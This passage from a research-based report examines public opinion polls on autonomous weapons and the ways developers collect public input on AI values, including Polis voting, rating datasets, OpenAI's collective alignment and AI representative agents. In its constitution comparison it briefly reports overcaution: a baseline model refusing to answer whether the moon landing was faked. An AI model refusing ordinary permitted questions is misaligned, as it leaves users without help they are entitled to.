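| None stated | 216 | – | 7% |
| Equal | 202 | 2.0 | 14% |
| Somewhat higher for the piloted drone | 188 | 10.2 | 62% |
| Much higher for the piloted drone | 204 | 1.2 (not significant) | 67% |

The percentages should be reliable, because only one whole number of people in each group reproduces the published ratios. The share choosing the autonomous drone rose about four and a half times, from 14% to 62%. The odds ratio of 10.2 is easy to misread as a tenfold increase in support.

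A modest safety advantage was therefore enough to raise support for the autonomous drone from a small minority to a majority. People demanded much more of self-driving cars, wanting them to be four or five times as safe as human drivers, but here choosing the piloted drone meant accepting more civilian deaths.

Making the advantage larger had little further effect, if any. Which drone was safer seems to have mattered more than how much safer it was. Even in the last group, a third of participants chose the drone that was much more likely to hit civilians.

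The 67% in that group could include people who thought the whole strike was wrong, because participants who answered "neither" still had to pick one of the drones. The figure therefore doesn't measure approval. The doubling from 7% to 14% was no longer significant when the researchers excluded people who misremembered the stated risk, or when they weighted the sample to match the population. The jump to 62% remained significant in both checks.

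### The risk people assume

The 7% figure depends partly on the risks people assume when the question doesn't state any. Rosendorf and colleagues showed the version without stated risks to another 300 Americans and asked them to guess the risk of misidentification. On average, they guessed about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. So when a question mentions no risk, most people still assume the autonomous drone is more dangerous.

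Both guesses are very high. The researchers based the risks they stated partly on records of US drone strikes, in which about one in eight people killed was a civilian. That isn't quite the same measure, but the comparison suggests that people assumed either drone would make a great many mistakes.

People who thought the autonomous drone was safer were more likely to choose it. This correlation alone doesn't prove that the belief caused the choice, since people who dislike the idea of robots killing people may also guess that a robot would kill the wrong person. The main experiment provides better evidence because participants were randomly assigned the risks they read about.

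Expected mistakes don't explain all of the opposition, though. When the stated risks were equal, 86% still chose the piloted drone. Some of them may not have believed the figures. Others may have had an objection that no figure would address. For example, one participant in the group without stated risks wrote that killing "needs to be done by human hands".

The researchers predict that the public will support autonomous weapons if these become better than humans at telling civilians from fighters. The experiment supports a weaker claim, because participants received the comparison as established fact. In a real war, the military would publish its figures, critics would dispute them, and many people wouldn't know whom to believe.

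### Accountability and dignity

Critics of autonomous weapons often argue that nobody could fairly be held responsible when one kills the wrong people. The researchers used the version with accountable officers to test whether removing that worry would raise support. About 16% of the group that read it chose the autonomous drone, compared with 14% when the risks were equal and the text didn't mention accountability. The difference could easily be due to chance. Each group had only about 200 people, so the test could have missed an effect of several percentage points. But the researchers also found no effect when they repeated it in a larger survey.

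In that survey of 1,037 people, 57% of respondents thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by the autonomous drone than for deaths caused by the other drone. But those who thought so were no less likely to choose the autonomous drone.

People may agree that autonomous weapons would be unaccountable when a survey suggests it, even if they had not thought of it themselves. In the 2020 Ipsos poll, about 53% of those opposed to autonomous weapons agreed with this criticism. In the drone experiment, only 8 of the 216 people who were not told about any risks mentioned responsibility when they explained their choice. The samples and questions differ, but giving people a list of reasons probably makes accountability look like a more common motive than it is.

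Another criticism is that being killed by a machine violates human dignity, because a machine can't understand what it means to take a life. A month after the experiment, 836 of the participants answered three questions about this: whether even terrorists deserve dignity, whether "only humans should be allowed to kill other humans", and whether an automated execution machine would violate prisoners' dignity more seriously than existing methods.

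Those who scored higher were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone. But this link is weak evidence about dignity. The statement that only humans should kill humans is close to a direct objection to autonomous weapons, so agreement with it would be expected to predict the choice. The link was also not significant when the researchers weighted the sample, or among people who had read that the piloted drone was riskier.

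Answers to direct questions suggest that people have a moral objection to autonomous weapons but don't think of it as a matter of dignity. In the survey comparing the drones, 41% thought that being killed by a computer program was less ethical than being killed by a human pilot, but 71% saw no difference in dignity. None of the written explanations in the main experiment used the word "dignity". Asking only about dignity would therefore miss much of the moral unease that a question about ethics reveals.

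### Results from other countries

In a 2026 study, the same three researchers and Anja Dahlmann ran a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons* summarises the results. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target influenced people similarly in all four countries, although overall support was higher in China.

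The study also varied whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state, but this made no significant difference. Millar and Moon had worried that mentioning terrorists would make people angry and more willing to approve of any weapon, and the Nigerian scenario was open to that criticism. This result makes it less likely that the choice of enemy explains the earlier findings.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a larger survey about military AI more broadly. In January 2026, Ipsos questioned 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate six uses were, from 1 to 7. These included uses that didn't involve killing, such as analysing satellite images or recommending evacuation routes, as well as lethal ones, such as identifying targets for air strikes. The last was a defence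 system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention".

The autonomous defence system got the lowest rating in every country, but its average fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom (3.89). The 2020 Ipsos poll seemed to show much stronger opposition, at 62%, but the surveys aren't directly comparable. An average can be near the middle even when many respondents are firmly opposed. The 2026 question also described a defensive system that destroys "units", which may have made respondents think of tanks before people. Jungherr and colleagues acknowledge that an attacking weapon would probably have met more principled opposition. Opinion may also have changed because drones have become a familiar part of the war in Ukraine.

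The survey also measured agreement with principled objections, such as the view that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. People who agreed strongly with these objections were no less supportive of the six uses taken together. The strongest predictor of support was whether people thought AI was good for society. Each extra point on the seven-point scale for this belief was associated with 0.45 points more support for military AI, other things being equal, compared with 0.17 points for each extra point on a scale of willingness to use military force.

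Principled opposition did matter for the autonomous defence system, though only about a quarter as much as belief in AI's benefits. Questions about "military AI" in general will therefore mostly measure what people think of AI and of armies. Their objection to machines that kill on their own becomes clear only when the question describes such a machine.

To the researchers' surprise, people who saw more risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. They may see AI as powerful and want their own country to have it before its enemies do. Alternatively, some respondents may tend to choose high numbers whatever the question, which would also make the link between support for military use and AI's perceived benefits look stronger than it is.

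### If other countries build them first

In Gallup's 2025 poll, more Americans supported developing autonomous AI weapons when asked to suppose that other countries had developed them first. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 39% supported the United States developing these weapons and 48% opposed it. If other countries developed them first, 53% were in favour and 32% against. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons* reports that the share strongly in favour rose by 13 points to 25%, and that the survey covered 3,128 adults in April and May.

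A poll by the research organisation Brookings had found almost the same shift in 2018, though among adult internet users and with more people undecided.

| Poll | Rivals not mentioned: support / oppose | Rivals have or are developing them: support / oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Brookings, 2018 | 30% / 39% | 45% / 25% |
| Gallup, 2025 | 39% / 48% | 53% / 32% |

In both polls, opponents led by 9 points when the question didn't mention rivals, and supporters led by about 20 when it did. The result seems robust, but it isn't purely an effect of wording, since people can sensibly want different things in a world where China has autonomous weapons than in one where nobody does. Gallup also appears to have asked the same people both questions. Some may have taken the second as an invitation to reconsider, so a split-ballot experiment might find a smaller shift.

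Horowitz has described the effect more dramatically. *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a lecture report in the student newspaper Colgate Maroon-News, quotes him as saying that people's moral qualms "go away" once adversaries are developing the technology. But in Gallup's poll, about a third of Americans remained opposed, and those who changed their minds may still have had qualms and decided that being defenceless was worse.

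"Developing" a weapon is also vague, since it could mean studying a prototype or sending thousands into battle. A 2026 poll by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, separated research from deployment and found that 21% of Americans wanted to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, 49% wanted to research them without deploying any, and 13% opposed even research. Some of the 53% in Gallup's poll probably had research in mind.

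ITIF also asked whether the country should research and develop these weapons to understand them and defend itself against enemies, even without deploying them, and 71% agreed. Mentioning enemies may have raised support very little, since 70% had already accepted at least research in the other question.

ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 79% of respondents in the same poll wanted a human always to make the final decision before any use of lethal force. Rocco's *New Poll* describes a 2026 poll by an advocacy group in which 75% said that decisions on lethal force should involve "meaningful human judgment". These figures are compatible with majority support for matching a rival's weapons programme, because people can want their country to have the technology and still want an officer to approve each strike. A politician could quote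 Gallup's 53% or ITIF's 79%, depending on which policy they wanted to defend.

### Moral conviction and expected outcomes

Polls group together everyone who opposes autonomous weapons, although some would change their minds much more easily than others. In the working paper *Morally Opposed*, Horowitz and Maxey (2020) suggested that public attitudes may reflect doubts about the weapons' effectiveness as much as moral qualms. In the published version, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) argue that the stability of an attitude depends on whether people hold it as a moral conviction and whether it concerns something inherent in the weapon or the outcomes of using it.

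People who oppose autonomous weapons on moral grounds may still change their minds in response to evidence. Someone may have complete moral conviction that killing civilians is wrong, and oppose autonomous weapons because they expect the weapons to kill more civilians. Good evidence that the weapons killed fewer could turn that person into a supporter. Someone who thinks a machine should never decide to kill a human has no such reason to change, however accurate the machine becomes. Others may oppose the weapons only because they seem unreliable or expensive, and a successful test could win them over.

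In the 2020 Ipsos poll, 66% of opponents agreed that letting machines decide to kill would "cross a moral line", and 42% worried about technical malfunctions. These figures add up to more than 100%, so some opponents must have had both concerns. Fixing the malfunctions would leave their moral objection in place, but the poll doesn't show whether that objection alone would keep them opposed.

The drone experiment comes closer to testing whether people would oppose autonomous weapons even if they spared civilians. When participants knew nothing about the risks, 93% chose the piloted drone, but only 33% did when it was much more likely to hit civilians. Most of the 93% therefore seem to have based their choice on the likely outcome. The 33% is a rough estimate of how many Americans would still oppose autonomous weapons that spared civilians, and it may be too high because some participants probably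 didn't believe the stated risks.

Greater familiarity with AI may not reduce the remaining opposition. *Adopting AI* (2023) compared American surveys from 2018 and 2020 and found that people who knew more about AI were more supportive of every autonomous application in the study except weapons. Opposition to military uses rose slightly between the two surveys.

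## How public input on AI values is collected

A chatbot makes an autonomous decision when it refuses a request, because no employee reads the request first. Surveys about loans, scans and weapons measure whether people accept such decisions. AI companies and researchers also ask people how the system should decide. Democratic input is an organised process for asking members of the public how an AI system should decide or how AI should be governed.

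The organisers choose the wording and answer options, as pollsters do, but they also have to turn thousands of answers into something a developer can use. Apart from citizens' juries and other forums where people hear evidence first, they mostly use five methods.

| Method | What people see | What they can answer | How organisers combine the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced dilemmas | Two outcomes of a crash | One or the other | Estimate how much each feature affects the choice |
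| Ratings | A chatbot's answers | A score, choice or ranking | Train a model to predict people's judgments |
| Open answers | A broad question | A few sentences | Sort the answers into categories and count them |
| Statements and votes | Short statements about AI | Agree, disagree or pass, and often new statements | Keep the statements with the widest support |
| AI representatives | An AI interviewer's questions | Anything, in a short chat | Have AI agents negotiate a policy |

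### Forced dilemmas

The Moral Machine, a website launched in 2016, asked visitors what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. Each dilemma showed two outcomes, such as staying on course and killing an elderly man or swerving and killing a girl, and visitors clicked on the one they preferred. The dilemmas varied the number, age, sex and social status of the possible victims, and whether they were crossing legally. In *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), Awad and colleagues analysed almost 40 million of these decisions in the same way as a conjoint experiment. Visitors tended to spare humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old.

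Bigman and Gray objected in 2020 that the Moral Machine website had no option for treating people equally. When they offered one, most people wanted the car to ignore age, sex and status. They concluded that the apparent preference for unequal treatment came from the format of the dilemmas.

A forced choice can make a minority preference look like a majority one. Suppose 70 people in 100 want self-driving cars to ignore age and 30 want them to spare the young. If the 70 are forced to choose and pick at random, about 35 of them will spare the young, and the organisers will report that 65% prefer to save younger people.

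The Moral Machine team defended its use of dilemmas in a published reply, and there is a reasonable case for forcing a choice. A "treat them equally" option doesn't tell a car which way to steer, so its programmers would still need a rule, such as staying in lane. The option may also attract people who would rather not think about an unpleasant question, as middle options do in polls. A forced choice can still reveal a strong preference. If everyone without a preference chose at random, a result of 90% for sparing the young would mean that about 80 people in 100 leaned that way.

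Dilemmas in which a self-driving car can save only one of two people measure whom respondents would save if they had to choose. They don't measure whether respondents want cars to make such distinctions at all, which a regulator would need to know first. Someone can lean towards saving a girl over an older person and still not want manufacturers to program cars to consider age.

### Ratings of model answers

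Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of chatbot answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers or score a single one. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgments, then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers get high predicted ratings. The developer also chooses the prompts and the criteria, such as "helpful" or "harmless", which raters can interpret differently.

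Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many ratings may not reflect genuine preferences. In a small test, 15 people rated the harmfulness of two pairs of requests from 1 to 100. The requests in each pair meant the same thing but used different words. The average rating moved by 17.7 points, which is a large effect if it is real.

This evidence is very weak because it comes from only two pairs and 15 people, and only one of the two shifts was statistically significant. The published spread implies that the average rating shifted by more than 25 points for one pair and less than 10 for the other. The paper also reports that only about 13% of participants, or two people, changed a rating by 15 points or more. For one pair to shift by 25 points on average, those two people would have had to move across nearly the whole scale, and everyone else almost 15 points in the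 same direction.

The researchers' better evidence comes from PluriHarms, an existing dataset in which 100 people rated, from 0 to 100, how harmful requests to an AI were. It contained three pairs of requests that the researchers judged equivalent.

| What both requests asked about | Average, first wording | Average, second wording | People whose ratings differed by over 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
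| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding security weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Running a nuclear reactor unsafely | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

Wording clearly moved the average for only one pair. For the app, more than a fifth of people gave very different ratings to the two versions, but their changes almost cancelled out. A split-ballot experiment would have missed this. A company can tolerate such inconsistency only if it averages many ratings per request.

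Even the reactor result may not be due to wording alone. One version asked how to override the reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and the other asked for a plan to maximise its power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. Someone could reasonably think the second had a more ordinary purpose, but that hardly explains why one person rated the first version 100 and the second 0.

Ghafouri and colleagues also looked at PRISM, a dataset from late 2023 in which people from many countries talked to chatbots and rated the answers. They found 44 cases where a person rated the same answer to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. One person rated a chatbot's polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes because they couldn't think of a preference that would explain the scores.

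The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases (57%) as non-attitudes, and all 25 concerned greetings, similar pleasantries or factual questions. Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, and the researchers attributed none of these to non-attitudes. PRISM is therefore better evidence that people rate trivial answers carelessly than that they have no views on moral ones. The researchers also selected the cases because they were inconsistent, so the 57% figure can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general.

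Inconsistent ratings can still affect what a chatbot learns. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points lower on average than the other half. Removing the most inconsistent people reversed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests, so a developer's choice of which raters to keep can change what is recorded as the public's view. The new verdicts aren't necessarily better, because someone who rates everything 100 is perfectly consistent. The researchers say they don't know whether such filtering would improve a trained model.

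### Open answers

PRISM also includes a survey that asked 1,500 English-speaking online workers to imagine instructing an AI model how to behave and to describe in their own words, in two to five sentences, the "characteristics, personality traits or features" it should have. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) sorted the answers into categories of values and counted them.

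Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49% of respondents, and no other value reached a quarter. Many people who asked for truth only wrote words like "factual" or "accurate", but those who explained themselves wanted different things. Some wanted expert consensus, others wanted all sides of an argument, and a few wanted unpopular claims that they thought political correctness was suppressing. A company could adopt "be truthful" as a rule with wide support and then find that the people who supported the rule disagreed about nearly every controversial answer.

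The averages in a reward model could also hide opposing views. About 15% of respondents mentioned whether AI should seem human, and 57% of them wanted it to while 33% didn't. Among the 11% who mentioned restrictions on what AI may say or do, 65% were in favour and 23% against.

Open questions still guide people, even without answer options. The PRISM question gave "professional assistance vs. storytelling" as an example of contexts where an AI might behave differently, and respondents who asked for different behaviour often mentioned those two contexts. The phrase "personality traits" may also have encouraged the 22% who asked for politeness.

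Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale treat the answers as "top of mind" views, since people wrote only about 40 words on average. A value that someone doesn't mention may still matter to them. For example, only 2% asked for privacy, but support would surely be far higher in a poll that asked directly whether chatbots should protect personal information. The percentages show what people think of first, but they are a poor guide to how many would support a rule.

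The categories also depend on the researchers' judgment. A second person independently sorted a tenth of the answers and agreed only moderately with the first (a score of 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Different coders could have reported noticeably different percentages from the same answers.

People's choices can also conflict with what they write. The researchers checked 50 PRISM conversations and found 12 with factual claims, 9 of which contained at least one error. In two cases, the user preferred the answer with the most errors. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, but people can ask for the truth without being able to recognise it, and a model trained on their choices would learn to produce whatever they found convincing.

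### Statements and votes

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, used open answers and voting to let 1,002 US adults help write rules for a chatbot (Huang, Liao and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). The sample matched the population on age, gender, income and region, but it left out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with friends or family.

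Participants used a version of Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. After 30 votes, they could add their own statements for others to vote on. They submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after the organisers removed duplicates and any they considered unclear, offensive or irrelevant.

The organisers wrote 21 statements to start the process, including "The AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities" and another in favour of free speech. Seven came directly from principles that Anthropic already used. Huang and colleagues think the starting statements probably made little difference to the result, because they were a small part of the final list. But in trials without them, participants were often confused and proposed things outside the project's scope, so the examples evidently taught people what kind of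 rule to write.

The organisers also rejected the statement "The AI should report illegal activity", because changing a chatbot's principles wouldn't enable it to contact the police. The rejection was sensible for training a chatbot in 2023, but it also removed a question about whether an AI should decide on its own to act against its user.

To choose among the remaining statements, the organisers used a measure called group-aware consensus. Software sorted participants into two groups according to how they had voted. A statement's score was the share who agreed in one group multiplied by the share who agreed in the other:

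consensus = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

Suppose 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller group support a statement. The larger group was nearly twice the size of the smaller one, so about 80% of all participants agree with the statement, but its score is only 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.86 × 0.86 ≈ 0.74. The cut-off was about 0.72, so only the second statement would have become a rule.

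*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper that otherwise praises the project, calls this process a kind of majority rule. That is only partly fair, because either of the two groups could block a statement. But the formula doesn't protect a minority spread across both groups. If 5% of participants object strongly to a rule and everyone else supports it, the rule passes easily. The votes also don't record how strongly anyone feels.

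The organisers based the cut-off on the number of distinct ideas in Anthropic's existing list of principles, known as its constitution, rather than on public opinion. They counted 95, then took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 as well. This made the two lists easier to compare, but a shorter list would have excluded some ideas that became rules, and a longer one would have included more divisive ideas.

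The team then merged similar statements and reworded them for training. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful", because the training method has an AI compare two possible answers and pick the one that better fits a principle. Participants had voted on how an AI should behave, but the training used their statements to rank answers. The model also had to handle conflicts between principles, since nobody had asked the participants which should take priority.

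About half the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities, and its principles more often described what an AI should do than what it shouldn't. To test the public constitution's effects, Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitution.

The model with the public constitution showed less social bias than the other model in all nine areas tested, such as disability, and did equally well on language and mathematics tests. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer. Human raters found little difference between the models in helpfulness or harmlessness. On political survey questions, the public model's answers were slightly less like those of Americans across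 the political spectrum than the other model's were. The researchers think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion, in line with the public's wish for impartiality. A developer may therefore have to choose between a model that follows people's principles and one that shares their opinions.

### From rankings to rules at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. The company wanted to compare their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Without reading the Model Spec, each participant ranked four AI-written answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts, which OpenAI had selected because people might disagree about the best response. Participants also explained their rankings, scored criteria for a good answer and could add their own criteria.

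An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. It agreed with the participants about 80% of the time, and OpenAI concluded that people largely agreed with the document. If the company counted agreement over pairs of answers, as it did in later work, random guessing would have agreed 50% of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the document. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training instead of the Model Spec. People who agree that one of four answers is best may still dislike the rule behind it or prefer an answer they weren't shown.

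Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI used two methods to turn these disagreements into proposed rules. An AI model looked for patterns and suggested changes that would bring the document closer to people's rankings, and a researcher read the answers and wrote proposals. The researcher noticed some things the AI missed, for example that participants would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI didn't show participants the final proposals, so it can't be sure it understood their views.

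Staff then decided which proposals to adopt. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI changed its guidance on political content, but didn't adopt proposals to allow political content tailored to particular audiences or erotica for adults, both of which participants had favoured. OpenAI's review had considered risks that participants couldn't see in a single conversation, such as mass political manipulation. These risks are a good reason for caution, but they also mean that the study had asked people for a judgment without telling them about a consideration that OpenAI thought could be decisive.

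In January 2026, OpenAI researchers published a follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which focuses on the criteria that the same participants had scored and written. For each prompt, participants rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), then could add their own. Nobody else saw an added criterion, so only the participant who wrote it rated it.

The organisers' criteria have an advantage over those that participants wrote. In the full version of the dataset, a criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A ready-made criterion that 16 people rated at 8 on average therefore counts twice as much as one that a single participant wrote and rated at 8. It makes sense to give more weight to ideas that many people have judged, but here, unlike on Polis, participants' own ideas had no chance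 to win other supporters.

The shorter version of the dataset keeps up to four highly rated criteria per prompt and drops any that conflict with them. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some participants wanted no moral commentary unless the user asked for it, while others wanted the answer to include drawbacks for women. Under the short list, the model should stay neutral and mention gender equality. That may be a good compromise, but someone who reads only the short list won't know that participants disagreed. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short list often reflects the dominant views among participants.

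The researchers also tested whether the criteria could predict people's preferences for new answers. In a study of 982 people, 685 of whom had taken part before, individuals preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The crowd's average ranking favored the higher-scoring answer about 75% of the time. The criteria therefore summarize the group's preferences fairly well but are a poor guide to any one person's.

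Public input is one of several sources OpenAI uses to revise its Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), any employee can propose a change, and staff from many departments approve the final text. They draw on feedback forms, published criticism, projects such as collective alignment, and problems OpenAI finds on its own.

### AI representatives

Few people have time to take part in every decision about AI. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, Google DeepMind, November 2026) tested whether AI agents could take part on their behalf. An agent briefly interviews a person, then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other people's agents. Another AI, the policy writer, drafts a policy and revises it after each round of discussion.

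The researchers first ran 1,000 discussions in which AI models also played the people being represented. The agents had to write rules for swarms, which are large groups of AI agents working together. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. On average, the simulated people rated their own group's policy 4.65 out of 5 for representing their views, and 90% of the time they found the rule they most wanted in it.

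The simulated people were nearly as happy with policies they had played no part in. Other groups' policies scored 3.97 and contained the simulated person's favourite rule 69% of the time. One likely reason is that a list of up to ten general rules can include almost everyone's favourite. Of the 1,000 policies, 916 required human approval for certain kinds of action. Supporters of that rule could still disagree about which actions need approval and how much delay is acceptable, but a policy can leave those details open. The simulated people may also have been too ready to agree, and real people might have been harder to please.

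Anthis and colleagues changed the task to produce real disagreement. Agents had to divide a fixed budget among four priorities, so more money for one meant less for another. On AI and the economy, for instance, the choices were growth, protecting jobs, taxing AI companies and a universal basic income. The same public could therefore appear united when asked to write principles but divided when asked to allocate a budget. Both results would be true, but a government that has to set priorities would learn much more from the budget.

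The budget format also added to the disagreement by design, because the researchers worded the priorities partly so that the simulated people would spread their money fairly evenly across all four. Some of the wording was far from neutral. The option to protect jobs included labour laws that would reserve work for humans "even if the humans are worse than AI", and an option on biological research included freedom from "red tape". Respondents had no way to say that they wanted to spend the money on something else.

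In thousands of further discussions between agents, the researchers varied the instructions that the simulated people gave their agents. They measured influence by how similar the final budget was to the one a person wanted:

similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences between the two budgets)

If someone wants to split the money 40/30/20/10 and the group chooses 25/25/25/25, the differences add up to 40 and the similarity is 80. A group can therefore easily score high even if it ignores everyone's preferences. The change in similarity is a better test. The table shows results from a version of the experiment in which all the agents ran on Google's Gemini models.

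| Change | Gain in similarity, in points |
|---|---|
| Having an agent in the discussion, compared with another group's budget | 6.2 |
| Agent told to write 100 words per message instead of 5 | about 3.4 |
| Agent told to be as uncooperative as possible instead of as cooperative as possible | about 3.1 |
| Agent told to state the person's preferred figures | 2.5 |
| Agent speaks last in each round instead of first | 1.8 |

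Telling an agent to write long messages had more than half the effect of being represented at all, while telling it to be more analytical had no detectable effect. In another version with models from five companies, agents running on Anthropic's Claude had the most influence and those running on Mistral's model had the least. If people could choose their own agents and instructions, those who knew which instructions worked, or could pay for a better model, would get more of what they wanted. Limiting every agent to the same number of words would remove the advantage of long messages.

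The 746 human participants, a US sample with quotas for age, gender, race and politics, did not take part in those tests of influence. Each tried three ways of setting a budget: joining a discussion with four AI agents, sending an agent to represent them, and being interviewed by a single AI that then wrote the policy alone. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated their satisfaction at 7.6 for joining in, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single AI. The researchers report that sending an agent closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and joining in, based on a questionnaire after each process. The figure was about 58% when people compared the three processes directly.

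Participants generally thought their agent had represented them accurately, though one felt it had been "steamrolled". They found sending an agent about as fair as taking part themselves, which in this study meant talking to machines. They were evenly divided when asked to compare sending an agent with a discussion among humans, which none of them had tried.

People's own preferred budgets also changed by an average of 15.4 points when they joined the discussion and 13.9 when an agent spoke for them. Some had probably learned something or heard a good argument. Others may simply have given a different answer the second time, like the person who rated the same greeting at 10, 50 and 100. To separate these two causes, the researchers would have needed a group that set its budget twice with no discussion in between.

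## Ways to make answers depend less on the question

Pollsters can find out how people interpret a question and how much their answers change when the wording changes. They can also give people enough information that a single phrase matters less. These remedies range from a few dozen interviews to five days of expert evidence.

### Testing a question on people first

In a cognitive interview, a researcher asks someone a draft question, then asks what they took it to mean and how they reached their answer. Gallup did this before adding questions about AI to its 2026 World Poll, which covers more than 140 countries. *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, by Lau and Nugroho, describes 48 interviews with users and non-users of AI in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom in November and December 2025.

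Most people took "AI" to mean chatbots, and some South Africans called AI tools in general "ChatGPT". Gallup tried an abstract definition, which said that AI enables computers to do things that usually require human thinking, but this definition confused people. The final version lists common uses, such as writing text and answering questions, and names tools that people in each country are likely to know.

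Asking whether AI made people "more hopeful or more worried" didn't work well either, because many felt both. One woman in India said she was "70% hopeful and 30% worried", and a British participant worried more about other people's jobs than about their own future. Gallup now asks a separate yes-or-no question about each feeling.

The interviews revealed misunderstandings that would not have been visible in a table of results. They don't show that the new questions give steadier answers. Testing that would take an experiment comparing the old and new versions. Gallup is waiting for the World Poll data before deciding whether the definition works equally well across countries and whether non-users can answer meaningfully.

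The new definition has a drawback for questions about autonomous decisions, because people who have just read that AI writes text and creates images will probably picture a chatbot when asked about parole. A pollster interested in parole would have to test that question in separate interviews, and should check whether people imagine a parole board approving the AI's decision. Such interviews might have explained why far more Swiss respondents accepted AI decisions than thought AI alone was the best way to decide.

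A small number of interviews can also miss common problems. Gallup averaged 12 interviews per country. If one person in ten misreads a question, there is about a 28% chance (0.9¹²) that none of 12 interviewees will misread it.

### Reporting a range

A pollster who runs a split-ballot experiment can publish the result for every version of the question and make the range the headline. For YouGov's 2023 experiment, the headline would be "57% to 61% support a pause, depending on the question".

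A single figure for public support of AI regulation can mislead. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (August 2025) reported 61% support for regulation to ensure economic stability and 68% for regulation to ensure public safety. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% of US adult citizens thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. Quinnipiac found that March that 74% thought the government wasn't doing enough. These polls differ in more than their wording, so measuring how much support varies with wording requires a split ballot.

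Chance also widens the range of results. If wording had made no difference in YouGov's experiment, the highest and lowest of its three results would still have been about 4.6 points apart on average, because each group had only about 330 people. The actual gap was 4 points. A pollster who divided 1,500 people among ten versions would get an average gap of nearly 13 points from chance alone, and could easily mistake it for a large framing effect. So it is better to test a few versions on large groups and publish the margin of error for each.

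The bigger weakness is that a range covers only the question wordings the pollster tested. A pollster can make opinion look firm by testing only wordings that mean nearly the same thing, or fickle by including an absurd question. The middle of the range isn't the public's true opinion either. Supporters and opponents of a policy could each write a version before the survey begins, which would at least stop one side from choosing both ends of the range.

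### Asking at several error rates

A pollster can ask about several systems that differ only in how often they are wrong, then plot support against the error rate to get a response curve. Repeating the questions with a different comparator gives a second curve, and the distance between the two shows how much the comparator matters.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government wants an AI system to decide benefit claims without an official reading them. A pollster randomly assigns 2,400 people to 12 versions of a question, 200 to each. Each version states one of six error rates for the AI and names either an experienced or a newly hired official as the alternative.

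| AI's error rate | Support, if the alternative is an experienced official | Support, if the alternative is a newly hired official |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 64% | 76% |
| 4% | 56% | 71% |
| 6% | 48% | 65% |
| 8% | 41% | 59% |
| 10% | 35% | 53% |
| 12% | 30% | 47% |

When the alternative is the experienced official, support falls from 56% to 48% as the error rate rises from 4% to 6%. That is 4 points per percentage point of error, so support crosses 50% at an error rate of about 4 + 6/4 = 5.5%. When the alternative is the newly hired official, support falls by 3 points per percentage point of error between 10% and 12%, and crosses 50% at about 10 + 3/3 = 11%.

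If a poll asked only about a system that is wrong in 6% of cases, a newspaper could report 48% support or 65%, depending on whether the system was compared with experienced or new staff. Neither figure would help a minister whose system turned out to be wrong in 8% of cases. At that error rate, 59% of people would accept the system in place of new staff, but only 41% would accept it in place of experienced staff. So the minister would need to find out who decides the claims now, which an opinion poll can't show.

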